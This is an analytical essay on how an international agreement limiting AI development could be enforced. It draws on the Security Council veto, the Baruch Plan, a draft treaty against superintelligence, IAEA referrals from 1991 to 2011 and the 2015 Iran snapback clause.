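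They would also have to decide who could start the countdown. In *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (2015), the law professor Jean Galbraith divides such clauses into three parts: who can activate them, what standard that actor must apply, and how long they take to work. Any one of seven countries could activate the Iran snapback, and it only had to believe that there was "significant non-performance". The Council then had thirty days to act. Before that, a separate dispute process could take up to 35 days, according to Security Council Report (2025). Galbraith thought these terms protected against arbitrary use well enough to be lawful, but "with little room to spare", and she advised higher thresholds for most future cases.

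If an AI agreement copied the Iran terms, one permanent member could accuse a rival's ally based only on its own belief, wait thirty days and veto any attempt to cancel the ban. A country that exports chips or AI services could use this to damage a competitor. Galbraith suggests others who could activate the ban, including two permanent members acting together, a majority of the Council or an international organisation. Giving this power to the AI agreement's inspection board would make a purely commercial accusation harder, but governments would lobby that board as they lobbied the IAEA's board over Iran.

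The same permanent member could also keep the ban in place indefinitely, since lifting sanctions ordinarily takes a new resolution that it could veto. David Caron, a legal scholar, called this the "reverse veto" in 1993. As Galbraith recounts in *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal* (2015), Caron proposed that the resolution creating a measure also set a different voting rule for ending it. A lawyer at one permanent member's UN mission quickly dismissed the idea. A fixed end date would be simpler, but it would let a permanent member that opposed the ban veto its renewal. If any nine members could lift the ban, no permanent member could keep it in place or end it alone.

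## The case for leaving enforcement to the agreement's own members

An agreement can also leave the Council out and let its own members punish a violator. The members would give up the Council's power to bind every country, but no permanent member could veto their action. Americans were already arguing over this idea in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy and insisted that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators.

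### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to represent the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the proposal on 14 June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), describes an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security. The authority would license and inspect all other atomic activities. Once the controls were working and the treaty had set punishments for violations, the United States would stop making atomic bombs, dispose of those it had and share its knowledge of how to produce atomic energy.

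Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences: illegally holding or using an atomic bomb, illegally holding or separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully obstructing its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. He demanded "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy, but did not seek to change the veto on any other subject. His main reason was speed, because he estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

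The speech did not settle who would carry out the punishment. The Commission's first report said that no government should have a veto over the control agency's work. But the Commission never spelled out how the agency would relate to the Security Council, according to a record held by the National Library of New Zealand. Under the plan, the Council might have voted on atomic violations without a veto, or treaty members might have acted on their own.

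Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a rival plan. States would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. When critics complained that this left enforcement to national governments, he replied that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. Any permanent member could have vetoed those sanctions. The United States replied in a memorandum that July that controls would be useless if a state that had signed the treaty could veto its enforcement. Gromyko rejected the whole memorandum, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past.

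On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Australian delegation's *Cablegram UN1072* (1946) lists Gromyko's main objections that day, which were that the report did not place atomic control within the Security Council system, that its veto proposals amounted to revising the Charter, and that it did not begin with a ban on atomic weapons.

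The plan to remove the veto then needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. In June 1948 the Council voted 9 to 2 for a resolution on the Commission's work, but the Soviet Union vetoed it, according to the U.S. Department of State (1948). The Council could agree only to send the Commission's reports to the General Assembly, which endorsed the plan 40 to 6 that November but had no power to impose it. Truman announced the first Soviet atomic explosion in September 1949. A month later, the governments that the Assembly had asked to look for common ground reported that the two sides still disagreed fundamentally, according to a chronology in an archive run by the human rights group ICAAD.

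### Whether the veto clause sank the plan

Two of Gromyko's three objections in December concerned the Council and its veto, but Baruch's attack on the veto may not have been what lost the treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, they concluded that the failure was "overdetermined", with several other causes working against any agreement.

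One obstacle was the order of the plan's stages, which would have started with a survey of Soviet resources and let the United States keep its bombs until a late stage. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium supplies and the state of its research before it got anything in return. The first detailed attack on the plan in *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, was about these stages. Inspection was another obstacle, because inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American planners what to bomb.

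Stalin probably did not want a deal in any case. After August 1945 he was committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. American support was weak too. Many officials valued the US monopoly and expected it to last for years, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mostly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe had much less historical work to draw on for the Soviet side than for the American one, but what they had suggests that a plan that kept the veto would also have failed.

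They go further and call the veto "strategically irrelevant". Wallace had explained why in 1946, arguing that if a state broke the treaty, the other signatories would be "free to take what action they feel is necessary", including going to war. Baruch was therefore fighting over a clause he didn't need. He may also have left himself little room to compromise by telling Americans how much the veto mattered.

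Wallace's argument is still the best one for leaving enforcement to members. A veto stops the Council from acting, but it does not oblige anyone to keep selling chips to a violator. If members can do enough on their own, the drafters of an AI agreement do not need to ask the permanent members to give up anything. But Wallace did not discuss the law, which leaves treaty members fairly free to restrict trade and much less free to use force.

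### What members can lawfully do

The simplest penalty is to stop selling chips to the violator. No general rule of international law obliges a country to export them, so suppliers can do this without first proving a breach in court. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion.

Trade agreements can complicate enforcement by members. World Trade Organization rules let governments restrict trade to protect their security, but in a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel ruled that it could review a government's use of that exception. The rules also exempt actions a government takes to meet its peacekeeping duties under the UN Charter, so an export ban would be easier to defend if the Security Council had ordered it.

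Members can also take away a violator's rights under the treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets the other parties suspend a treaty for a state that has committed a material breach, but only if they all agree, so a single ally of the violator could block the suspension. Drafters can set a lower threshold in their own treaty, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does in the rule its members later used against Syria. Suspending an entire AI treaty could also release the violator from inspections and training limits, so members would do better to withdraw benefits, such as access to chips, and keep the obligations in force.

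Some penalties, such as freezing a central bank's reserves or suspending an aviation agreement, would normally be illegal, but international law excuses them as countermeasures when they respond to an earlier breach. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001. The injured state must first call on the violator to comply and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights before doing so. Its countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and must stop once the violator complies.

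The Commission left open whether uninjured states may also take countermeasures. This question should matter less for AI than for most subjects, because the Commission counts every other party as injured when one state's breach radically changes the position of them all. It gives disarmament treaties as an example. A limit on AI training would probably qualify, because a secret training run by one state would undercut everyone else's reason for holding back. But countermeasures may target only a state that has broken its obligations, so members could not use them against a country that never joined the agreement and keeps supplying the violator.

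Countermeasures may not involve force. The Charter allows states to use force against each other only with the Council's authorisation or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments accept self-defence against an attack that is about to begin, but far fewer accept it against a danger that might take years to arrive. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. A data centre training a model looks even less like an armed attack than that reactor did, and the agreement's members cannot make bombing one lawful by voting for it among themselves. They can lawfully make a violator poorer and slow it down. They can also monitor it, as the governments that set up their own team to monitor sanctions on North Korea do.

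### A draft agreement against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty that relies on members for enforcement and goes well beyond the usual legal limits on force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly below the scale of leading models in August 2025. It would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be housed in a monitored facility. The researchers concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

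Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body under it tracks chips and coordinates inspections. The commentary compares the Executive Council to the IAEA Board, but the Board decides by majority, while the Executive Council needs consensus for everything it initiates.

Under Article XI, a state accused of a violation by another party must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the accuser isn't satisfied, it can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection of the suspected site. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the "Protective Actions" in Article XII. According to the commentary, the Executive Council could also pass its recommendations to the General Assembly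 and the Security Council.

Suppose the United States suspects that China has hidden a large computing cluster and asks for an inspection, which needs China's consent. If China refuses, the United States might produce satellite images. But China could deny that they show a violation and block the Executive Council from calling for sanctions, because nothing in the draft requires an accused member to recuse itself. China could also protect a friendly state that hosted the cluster, and the United States could do the same for its own companies and allies. Each would have a veto much like the one it already holds in the Security Council, so taking the case there would not help.

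| Decision | Rule in the draft | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Inspectors from both countries approve it in writing | The run does not start |
| Emergency tightening of a limit | The technical body's head can order it for 30 days, then the Executive Council must approve | The old limit returns |
| Challenge inspection | Consensus | No inspection |
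| Violation finding or call for sanctions | Consensus | No finding and no call |
| Protective Action | Any party decides for itself | The action can go ahead |

The veto helps in the first case, because the two countries must agree before anything risky begins, but for inspections and penalties the default favours the violator. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the chemical weapons treaty, which has the opposite default. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it. The United States and China both accepted this rule, although no member requested such an inspection in the treaty's first twenty-five years.

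Article XII gets around the deadlock by letting each state act alone. If a party has credible evidence that anyone, member or not, is developing superintelligence or is about to, it may take "necessary and proportionate" action, including sabotaging the project with a cyberattack, seizing chips or destroying a facility by military force. Except in an emergency, it should try milder steps first, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, but if the United States or China had carried out the attack, that country could presumably block any finding that it had gone too far.

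Scher and colleagues want these powers in writing because they think an open threat deters better and written limits might prevent abuse. They base the powers on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, which they take to cover pre-emptive action. Most governments would probably reject that reading if it were applied to a training run. The promise not to retaliate could not bind a country that never signed, and where the draft conflicts with the Charter, the Charter prevails. The precedents in the commentary include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These show that states sometimes take such action, but not that it is legal. The threat would also be least credible against the United States and China, which have nuclear weapons and are the most likely to build superintelligence.

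### Countries outside the agreement

The agreement would not bind outsiders, so members have to put countries at a disadvantage for staying out. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an undated sister version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have members normally approve AI chip sales to one another and refuse them to everyone else. Even a member could buy chipmaking machines only after an assessment of how likely it was to divert them or leave the treaty.

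The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals offers some encouragement. It restricted trade with countries that had not joined, and every UN member eventually joined. But it also helped poorer countries pay for the change, and industry had found substitutes for many of the chemicals, so the trade rules only partly explain the protocol's success.

Supply restrictions also have a mixed record on AI chips. Gomes points out that buyers who lose access can smuggle chips, rent computing power abroad or use larger numbers of weaker chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 despite American export restrictions. But China opposed those restrictions, and a ban that the United States and China both enforced would leave buyers with far fewer alternatives. If China stayed out, the members' ban would let many chips through, but the Security Council would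 do no better, since China could veto a ban there.

The case of Taiwan, the leading chipmaker, weakens the claim that only the Council can reach everyone. Taiwan is not a UN member, so even a Council ban would depend partly on its willingness to comply. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the IAEA and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

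### The strong punishing the weak

Weaker countries could fairly object that the states with the most chips would be judging everyone else. According to a count cited by Gomes, China and the United States together host 49 cloud regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world hosts 52. In the November 2025 draft, the Executive Council could amend the agreement by consensus, while other parties could only suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards.

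Recent American policy would add to the suspicion that such penalties serve commercial interests. In January 2025 Washington issued a rule capping the computing power companies could send to particular countries, then withdrew it in May. In August it let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. A government that lost its chip supply on safety grounds could point to that deal and ask what an exemption would cost. The Soviet Union had similar suspicions in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe quote a physicist advising its delegation, who predicted that any international control body would "in reality" probably be American.

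Supporters of member enforcement can reply that the Security Council does not treat states equally either. Members could also make their own system fairer by writing the penalties into the treaty and letting a broader body decide whether a breach had occurred. The sister draft takes the second approach. Its Executive Council, with five seats for the Security Council's permanent members and ten for elected states, approves inspections and finds violations by majority vote with no veto. The draft acknowledges limited expertise in international law, but on this point its design is closer to the IAEA Board than the version led by the United States and China is.

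Each draft would probably struggle to attract the states that the other suits. Under the sister draft, elected members from Africa or Latin America could help send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre, and the November 2025 commentary acknowledges that powerful states will join only if an agreement serves their interests. The United States and China took a comparable risk with their chemical plants, but those plants mattered much less to their rivalry than AI does.

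## What the Council did with IAEA findings from 1991 to 2011

Between 1991 and 2011 the IAEA Board reported six countries to the Security Council for breaking their safeguards obligations, including North Korea more than once. No permanent member vetoed a resolution on any of these referrals. Yet the Council took thirteen and a half years to impose binding sanctions on North Korea, and it never adopted anything about Syria's hidden reactor. Either the prospect of a veto held the Council back, or something else did.

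Most of the dates below come from *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), which Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Most of the vote counts come from Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015), and the 2003 count comes from the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003).

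| Board's report | Board vote | Council's first response | First binding measure | Time from report | Veto cast or threatened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, July 1991 | Large majority | Resolution 707, August 1991 | Resolution 707 (sanctions already in force) | 1 month | None in 1991 |
| Romania, June 1992 | No vote | None | None | – | None |
| North Korea, April 1993 | 28–2, 4 abstaining | Statement, April 1993 | Resolution 1718, October 2006 | 13½ years | None cast; China got the first resolution softened |
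| North Korea, February 2003 | 31–0, 2 abstaining | Letter passed to experts, February 2003 | Resolution 1718, October 2006 | 3 years 8 months | China threatened one in July 2006 |
| Libya, March 2004 | No vote | Statement, April 2004 | None | – | None |
| Iran, February 2006 | 27–3, 5 abstaining | Statement, March 2006 | Resolution 1696, July 2006 (sanctions from December) | 6 months (10½ to sanctions) | None cast; Russia and China got drafts softened |
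| Syria, June 2011 | 17–6, 11 abstaining | Nothing adopted | None | – | None cast; Russia denied the Council had a role |

The cases of Romania and Libya do not show whether the Council would penalize a violator, because both governments had disclosed the violations themselves. Romania's new government told the agency in 1992 that the Ceaușescu regime had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium, and asked for an inspection. Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its weapons programmes. The Board reported both cases to the Council "for information" and sought no penalty.

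The Council acted fastest on Iraq because it had started before the Board did. In April 1991, weeks after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. It assigned the nuclear inspections to the IAEA's Director General, bypassing the Board, where Iraq then had a seat. The Board made its finding in July, based on those inspections. Few governments wanted to shield a country that had just lost a war the Council had authorised, so Iraq is a poor guide to how the Council treats an ordinary referral.

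In 1997 Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, informally suggested that the Council could declare Iraq's nuclear disarmament complete. According to Findlay, the United States did not want to give other members an argument for lifting sanctions, though serious questions about chemical and biological weapons also remained. The Council did not end the agency's special mandate until 2007, or the last weapons-related sanctions until December 2010.

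In March 2003 France threatened to veto a draft resolution that would have cleared the way for an invasion of Iraq. The sponsors withdrew it, and the United States and the United Kingdom invaded anyway. IAEA inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and they turned out to be right, so the threatened veto would not have protected a proven violator.

### North Korea from 1993 to 2006

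North Korea's first case began when IAEA samples suggested that it had separated plutonium at least once more than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites under a special inspection, which goes beyond routine ones. North Korea refused, and on 1 April the Board found it in noncompliance, with China and Libya voting against.

The Council issued a mild statement a week later and needed another month to agree on resolution 825. According to Findlay, Chinese opposition weakened the resolution from demanding that North Korea return to compliance to calling on it to do so. In June 1994 North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of past plutonium production. The Board reported the country again and cut off the agency's non-medical technical aid. North Korea left the IAEA three days later.

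The United States then began circulating a plan for staged sanctions, but shelved it when former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and reopened talks. The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea froze its main nuclear site in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. As a result, the United States, the Council's main advocate of sanctions, did not seek any for the next eight years.

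The arrangement collapsed in late 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA Board reported North Korea to the Council on 12 February 2003, by 31 votes to none, with Cuba and Russia abstaining.

The Council first passed the IAEA's letter on North Korea to its members' experts, according to UN News' *Security Council refers IAEA letter on DPR of Korea to experts first*. It discussed the matter on 9 April, one day before North Korea's withdrawal was due to take effect. Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Week in Review 11 April 2003* (2003) records that China had already stalled a statement criticising North Korea, and that its foreign ministry said it was "not appropriate" for the Council to get involved. VOA's *Security Council Fails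 to Agree on Statement Condemning N. Korea's Nuclear Program* (2003) reported that members did not agree on any statement. That does not fit Findlay's later history, which says the Council called on North Korea to "remedy urgently" its noncompliance.

This was not a veto, even a hidden one in the strict sense. The Council issues statements only by consensus, so any of the fifteen members could have blocked one. Nor did the United States want much more than it got. Its ambassador, John Negroponte, said he was satisfied with the session. Du Preez and Potter (2003), in *North Korea’s Withdrawal From the NPT*, written that same week, observed that Washington had helped put the issue on the agenda but did not press for action. They list several other reasons for the Council's caution:

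- The war in Iraq had split its members.
- North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war.
- Pakistan, then an elected member, had never joined the treaty and had reportedly cooperated with North Korea on missiles and enrichment.

China began hosting six-country talks that August, and the Council left the matter alone for three years.

The Council returned to the subject only after North Korea launched seven missiles in July 2006. Japan proposed a resolution under Chapter VII. China said it would veto any such text, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council adopts compromise resolution putting sanctions on North Korea* (2006). Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom then softened the language to avoid a Chinese veto, the Washington Times (2006) reported. Resolution 1695, which the Council adopted unanimously on 15 July, did not mention Chapter VII.

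The compromise left the resolution's legal force unclear. JURIST described the resolution as calling on states to impose weapons-related sanctions, while UN News' *Security Council demands that DPR Korea suspend ballistic missile activities* said it "required" states to block goods and money for North Korea's missile and weapons programmes. A government that wanted to keep trading could read the resolution as a request rather than an obligation.

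On 9 October North Korea tested a nuclear device. Five days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1718, with bans on heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries. The resolution invoked Chapter VII but, as China and Russia wanted, cited Article 41, which covers sanctions and excludes force.

China's July veto threat is the clearest evidence from this period that the veto weakened a penalty. It delayed binding sanctions on North Korea by 91 days, though sanctions in July would probably not have stopped a test only three months away. The lack of sanctions in the previous three years is harder to attribute to the veto, because nobody had proposed a sanctions draft for China to threaten. China had its veto throughout, but its opinion of North Korea changed in October, and it did not veto a sanctions resolution on the country until 2022.

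### How Russia and China came to vote for sanctions on Iran

The Board took far longer to refer Iran to the Council than the Council then took to impose sanctions. An Iranian opposition group exposed the sites at Natanz and Arak in August 2002, and the Board referred the case in February 2006, about 42 months later. The Council imposed its first sanctions about ten and a half months after the referral.

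Findlay describes how the delay built up. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, wrote of Iran's "breaches" and "failures" but avoided the word "non-compliance", which he thought would prejudge the Board's decision. Agency lawyers advised him that he could choose whether to use it. His November 2003 report also stated that there was so far no evidence linking Iran's undeclared work to a weapons programme, which infuriated the US government. He had just failed to prevent the invasion of Iraq, and he feared that Iran, if pressed too hard, would withdraw from the treaty as North Korea had.

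France, Germany and the United Kingdom were negotiating with Iran, and in November 2004 they agreed not to support a referral to the Security Council as long as Iran suspended enrichment. That deal collapsed in 2005 after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad became president. The three governments then drafted a resolution to refer the case, but they removed the referral after Russia and China objected. That September, the IAEA Board found Iran in noncompliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, but did not set a date for the referral.

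Russia and China accepted a referral at a meeting in London in January 2006, on condition that the Council wait until March before acting. The Board approved the referral a few days later, 27 to 3. Both countries had agreed to involve the Council without agreeing to any sanctions, and they bargained over each step that followed.

| Resolution | Vote | What it added | What Russia and China kept out or softened |
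|---|---|---|---|
| 1696, July 2006 | 14–1 | Demand that Iran suspend enrichment within a month | Any automatic penalty for refusing |
| 1737, December 2006 | 15–0 | Ban on nuclear and missile supplies; asset freezes | Supplies for light-water reactors exempt; travel ban reduced to a call for vigilance |
| 1747, March 2007 | 15–0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports; more asset freezes | Arms sales to Iran left to states' "restraint" |
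| 1803, March 2008 | 14–0, 1 abstaining | Travel ban on some officials | Vigilance over two large banks, not asset freezes |
| 1835, September 2008 | 15–0 | Nothing new | All further sanctions |
| 1929, June 2010 | 12–2, 1 abstaining | Ban on selling Iran tanks, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons; panel of experts | No limits on oil and gas; most air-defence missiles outside the ban |

Some of these concessions protected particular contracts. Russia was building a light-water reactor at Bushehr, and an exemption in resolution 1737 let it finish. Russia had also agreed to sell Iran S-300 air-defence missiles, which the 2010 ban did not clearly cover, although Russia itself cancelled the sale a few months later. China bought a lot of Iranian oil, and resolution 1929 only noted a possible link between Iran's energy revenue and its nuclear work in the preamble.

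Other concessions were diplomatic. In mid-2006 the five permanent members and Germany offered Iran trade and nuclear cooperation if it stopped enriching uranium, and the United States said it would join the talks. The sanctions resolutions promised to suspend sanctions if Iran complied. Russia and China could therefore present a vote for sanctions as a vote for negotiation. By September 2008 relations with Russia had worsened over its war in Georgia, and the Council could only repeat its earlier demands.

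By 2010 Washington was also offering Russia and China benefits unrelated to Iran's centrifuges. It had cancelled plans, strongly opposed by Russia, for missile-defence sites in Poland and the Czech Republic, and in May it lifted sanctions on four Russian organisations, including the state arms exporter. American officials also encouraged Gulf oil producers to reassure China about its oil supplies. The timing suggests a bargain but does not prove one. The officials denied trading missile defence for a vote, and Russia had other reasons to harden its position, mainly the secret enrichment plant near Qom that Western leaders had revealed in September 2009.

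None of the six resolutions stopped Iran from enriching uranium. The measures that hurt its economy most came from the United States and the European Union, which targeted its banks and oil exports from 2010 to 2012. Russia and China had limited what the Council required, but they had not prevented other governments from doing more. When Western governments asked companies and other countries to go further, they could cite the Council's calls for vigilance over Iranian banks and its remark about energy revenue.

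The whole sequence depended on both countries being willing to let a case begin. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) mentions that sequence but judges Council action unlikely after the 2026 referral, which both countries opposed.

### Syria's destroyed reactor

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria in September 2007. The United States believed it was a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help but did not tell the IAEA until April 2008. By the time inspectors visited that June, Syria had razed the site and put up a new building, and it would not let the inspectors see the debris. They found particles of processed uranium. Syria attributed the particles to Israeli bombs and maintained that the destroyed building had been a missile factory.

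Syria refused further access, and the case stalled for three years. The agency never requested a special inspection, although several Western states wanted one. ElBaradei thought it had no clear legal basis, which Findlay finds odd given the evidence. According to a leaked American cable, an adviser to British Prime Minister Gordon Brown told ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, that he could not slay too many dragons at once. Iran was already taking up most of the agency's attention.

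In May 2011 Amano reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor. On 9 June the Board found Syria in noncompliance for building the reactor without declaring it, and referred the case to the Council. Only 17 of the 35 members voted in favour. Russia and China voted against, and 11 abstained.

That vote makes it hard to accept UNIDIR's conclusion that every noncompliance finding had an overwhelming majority. Findlay instead sees a steady decline in support since 1991. But his chart covers only the first finding against each country, so it omits the 31 to 0 vote on North Korea in 2003 and the 27 to 3 vote to refer Iran. The Board seems to have been less divided when the violator was openly defiant and the danger was current.

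Russia argued that Syria might have done wrong but that the site "no longer exists" and so threatened nobody. This was an excuse, but also a legal argument, since sanctions require a threat to peace. The argument was weak because Syria had not explained where the reactor's fuel would have come from, and the inspectors wanted to visit three other sites that might have been connected to the reactor.

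An IAEA official briefed the Council behind closed doors that July, but the Council adopted nothing, and no sponsor put a draft to a vote. In October, Russia and China vetoed a resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence against protesters, so Western diplomats had good reason to expect them to veto a resolution on Syria's nuclear activities too.

Even so, a sanctions draft might have failed without a veto. Brazil, India and South Africa, which had abstained on the Board, also sat on the Council that year, as did Syria's neighbour Lebanon. All four abstained on the October resolution, which got nine votes in favour, the minimum required. A sanctions draft with the same support would have failed if even one of those nine governments had withheld its vote because the reactor was already destroyed.

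### Why the Council held back

No single cause fully explains any of these cases. The veto threat over North Korea in July 2006 is well documented, and an expected veto probably helped keep Syria off the Council's agenda. But the United States preferred talks with North Korea from 1994 to 2002 and did not seek sanctions in early 2003. The Europeans delayed Iran's referral to the Council for the sake of their own negotiations.

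Doubts about evidence after the Iraq war slowed the Iran case more than the others. They mattered less for North Korea, which had expelled inspectors and announced that it was leaving the treaty, so there was little left to prove. The war hurt that case by dividing the Council. UNIDIR notes that no member state openly disputed the IAEA's technical findings in any of these cases. Governments argued instead about what the findings meant and whether a penalty would help.

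The Board's delays are also partly connected to the veto. Findlay thinks the Board may prefer to keep a case rather than refer it because the Council is unpredictable and any permanent member can block action. A governor who expects a referral to achieve nothing useful has less reason to force a divisive vote. An AI inspection board would probably be just as reluctant to refer cases if it had to report to the same Council.

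There are too few cases to tell how much each cause mattered. Romania and Libya cooperated, and the Council acted first on Iraq, which leaves only North Korea, Iran and Syria for comparison. Each of those three had ties to Russia, China or both. No comparable violator lacked such ties, so these cases can't show how the Council would have treated one without them.

The veto alone cannot explain the Council's decisions, because China and Russia each changed position within a single case while the voting rules stayed the same. China resisted binding sanctions on North Korea in July 2006 and voted for them in October. Russia opposed referring Iran to the Council in September 2005 and voted to sanction it fifteen months later. The veto made both governments' consent necessary, and events such as a nuclear test could lead them to give it.

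A count of cast vetoes would show zero for every referral in the period. Resolution 1695 would look like a success because it passed 15 to 0, although China had forced its sponsors to drop the part they most wanted. The count would also leave out the weaker clauses in the Iran resolutions and the draft on Syria's reactor that nobody put to a vote.

The veto does not explain every weak clause. Sanctions on North Korea and Iran needed Chinese and Russian cooperation to work, so the sponsors would have had to bargain for it even under majority voting, though they might have conceded less.

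### Whether ties to a permanent member protect violators

There have been too few nuclear referrals for a statistical test, so the nearest evidence comes from research on the UN's response to international crises. *Following the Flag or Following the Charter?* (Beardsley and Schmidt, 2012) covers crises from 1945 to 2002 and finds that a conflict's severity and potential to escalate predicted the extent of UN involvement better than the permanent members' interests did.

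This result offers defenders of the Council some reassurance, but not much about nuclear or AI enforcement. UN involvement includes mediation and other steps that nobody needs to veto, whereas sanctions punish a particular government. A hidden weapons programme also causes no casualties at first, so it would score low on the kind of severity that draws the UN in. If anything, the result suggests that the Council responds better to visible violence than to inspectors' reports.

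A state may also be protected before its case reaches the Council. The Board never reported South Korea or Egypt, both close partners of the United States, to the Council. South Korean scientists had enriched milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000 and separated some plutonium, without telling the agency. Egypt had repeatedly failed to report nuclear material and facilities. Goldschmidt believed that the Board spared Egypt partly to avoid putting it in the same category as Iran.

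Romania's breach was also tiny, yet the Board reported it to the Council, though only for information. This makes the Board look inconsistent but does not prove favouritism. Romania's new government had asked for the inspection, and ElBaradei thought it wanted to discredit the old regime, so a report to the Council suited it. South Korea and Egypt cooperated with inspectors, and some of Egypt's undeclared work was up to forty years old. A veto cannot explain why the Board did not report them, because no Board member has one.

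### Deterrence before any referral

The referral record also leaves out governments that never started a weapons programme because they feared the penalty. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller tried to measure this effect using country data from 1950 to 2000. He argued that American sanctions became a credible threat in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote them into law. After that, countries that depended heavily on the United States for trade or security were less likely to start seeking nuclear weapons.

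On this account, the countries that went ahead were mostly those with the least to lose. North Korea fits the pattern, since its economy was already one of the most isolated in the world when the Council took up its case. Sanctions usually failed against such countries, so a study of referred states alone would underestimate what the threat of sanctions achieves.

But Miller studied the threat of American sanctions, which no other permanent member could veto. Countries that depended on the United States often also had its military protection, so they had less need of a bomb. His findings are weak evidence about whether a threat of Council sanctions would deter a government, especially one that expects Russia or China to protect it.

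A threat also deters only governments that expect to be caught. Eight cases reached the Board, and UNIDIR found that routine inspections had exposed the breach in only two of them, North Korea's and Egypt's. Confessions or information from outside the agency revealed the other six. Some governments had evidently judged the risk of detection low enough to take.

If Miller's pattern held for AI, a threat to cut off chips would most deter the many countries that have to import them and least deter the United States and China.

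## Iran from 2015 to 2026: a penalty designed to take effect without a vote

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council agreed to lift the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. The other parties to the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, were the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. If Iran later broke the limits, Russia or China could veto a resolution to restore the sanctions. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, therefore included a snapback clause, under which the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

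France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the clause ten years later, over Russian and Chinese objections. Their experience is probably the best available evidence on whether a penalty agreed in advance survives later opposition from permanent members.

### The clause

The text of resolution 2231, which the United Nations (2015) published with its record of the meeting, sets out the procedure:

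1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes amounts to "significant non-performance". The EU cannot do this, because the clause gives the right only to states.
2. Any Council member may propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on that draft within 30 days of the notification. As usual, the draft needs nine votes and no veto.
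4. If the Council does not adopt it, the six resolutions of 2006 to 2010 apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The state that sent the notification can stop the process by telling the Council, before the 30 days are up, that the issue has been resolved. Otherwise, only a Council resolution can stop it.

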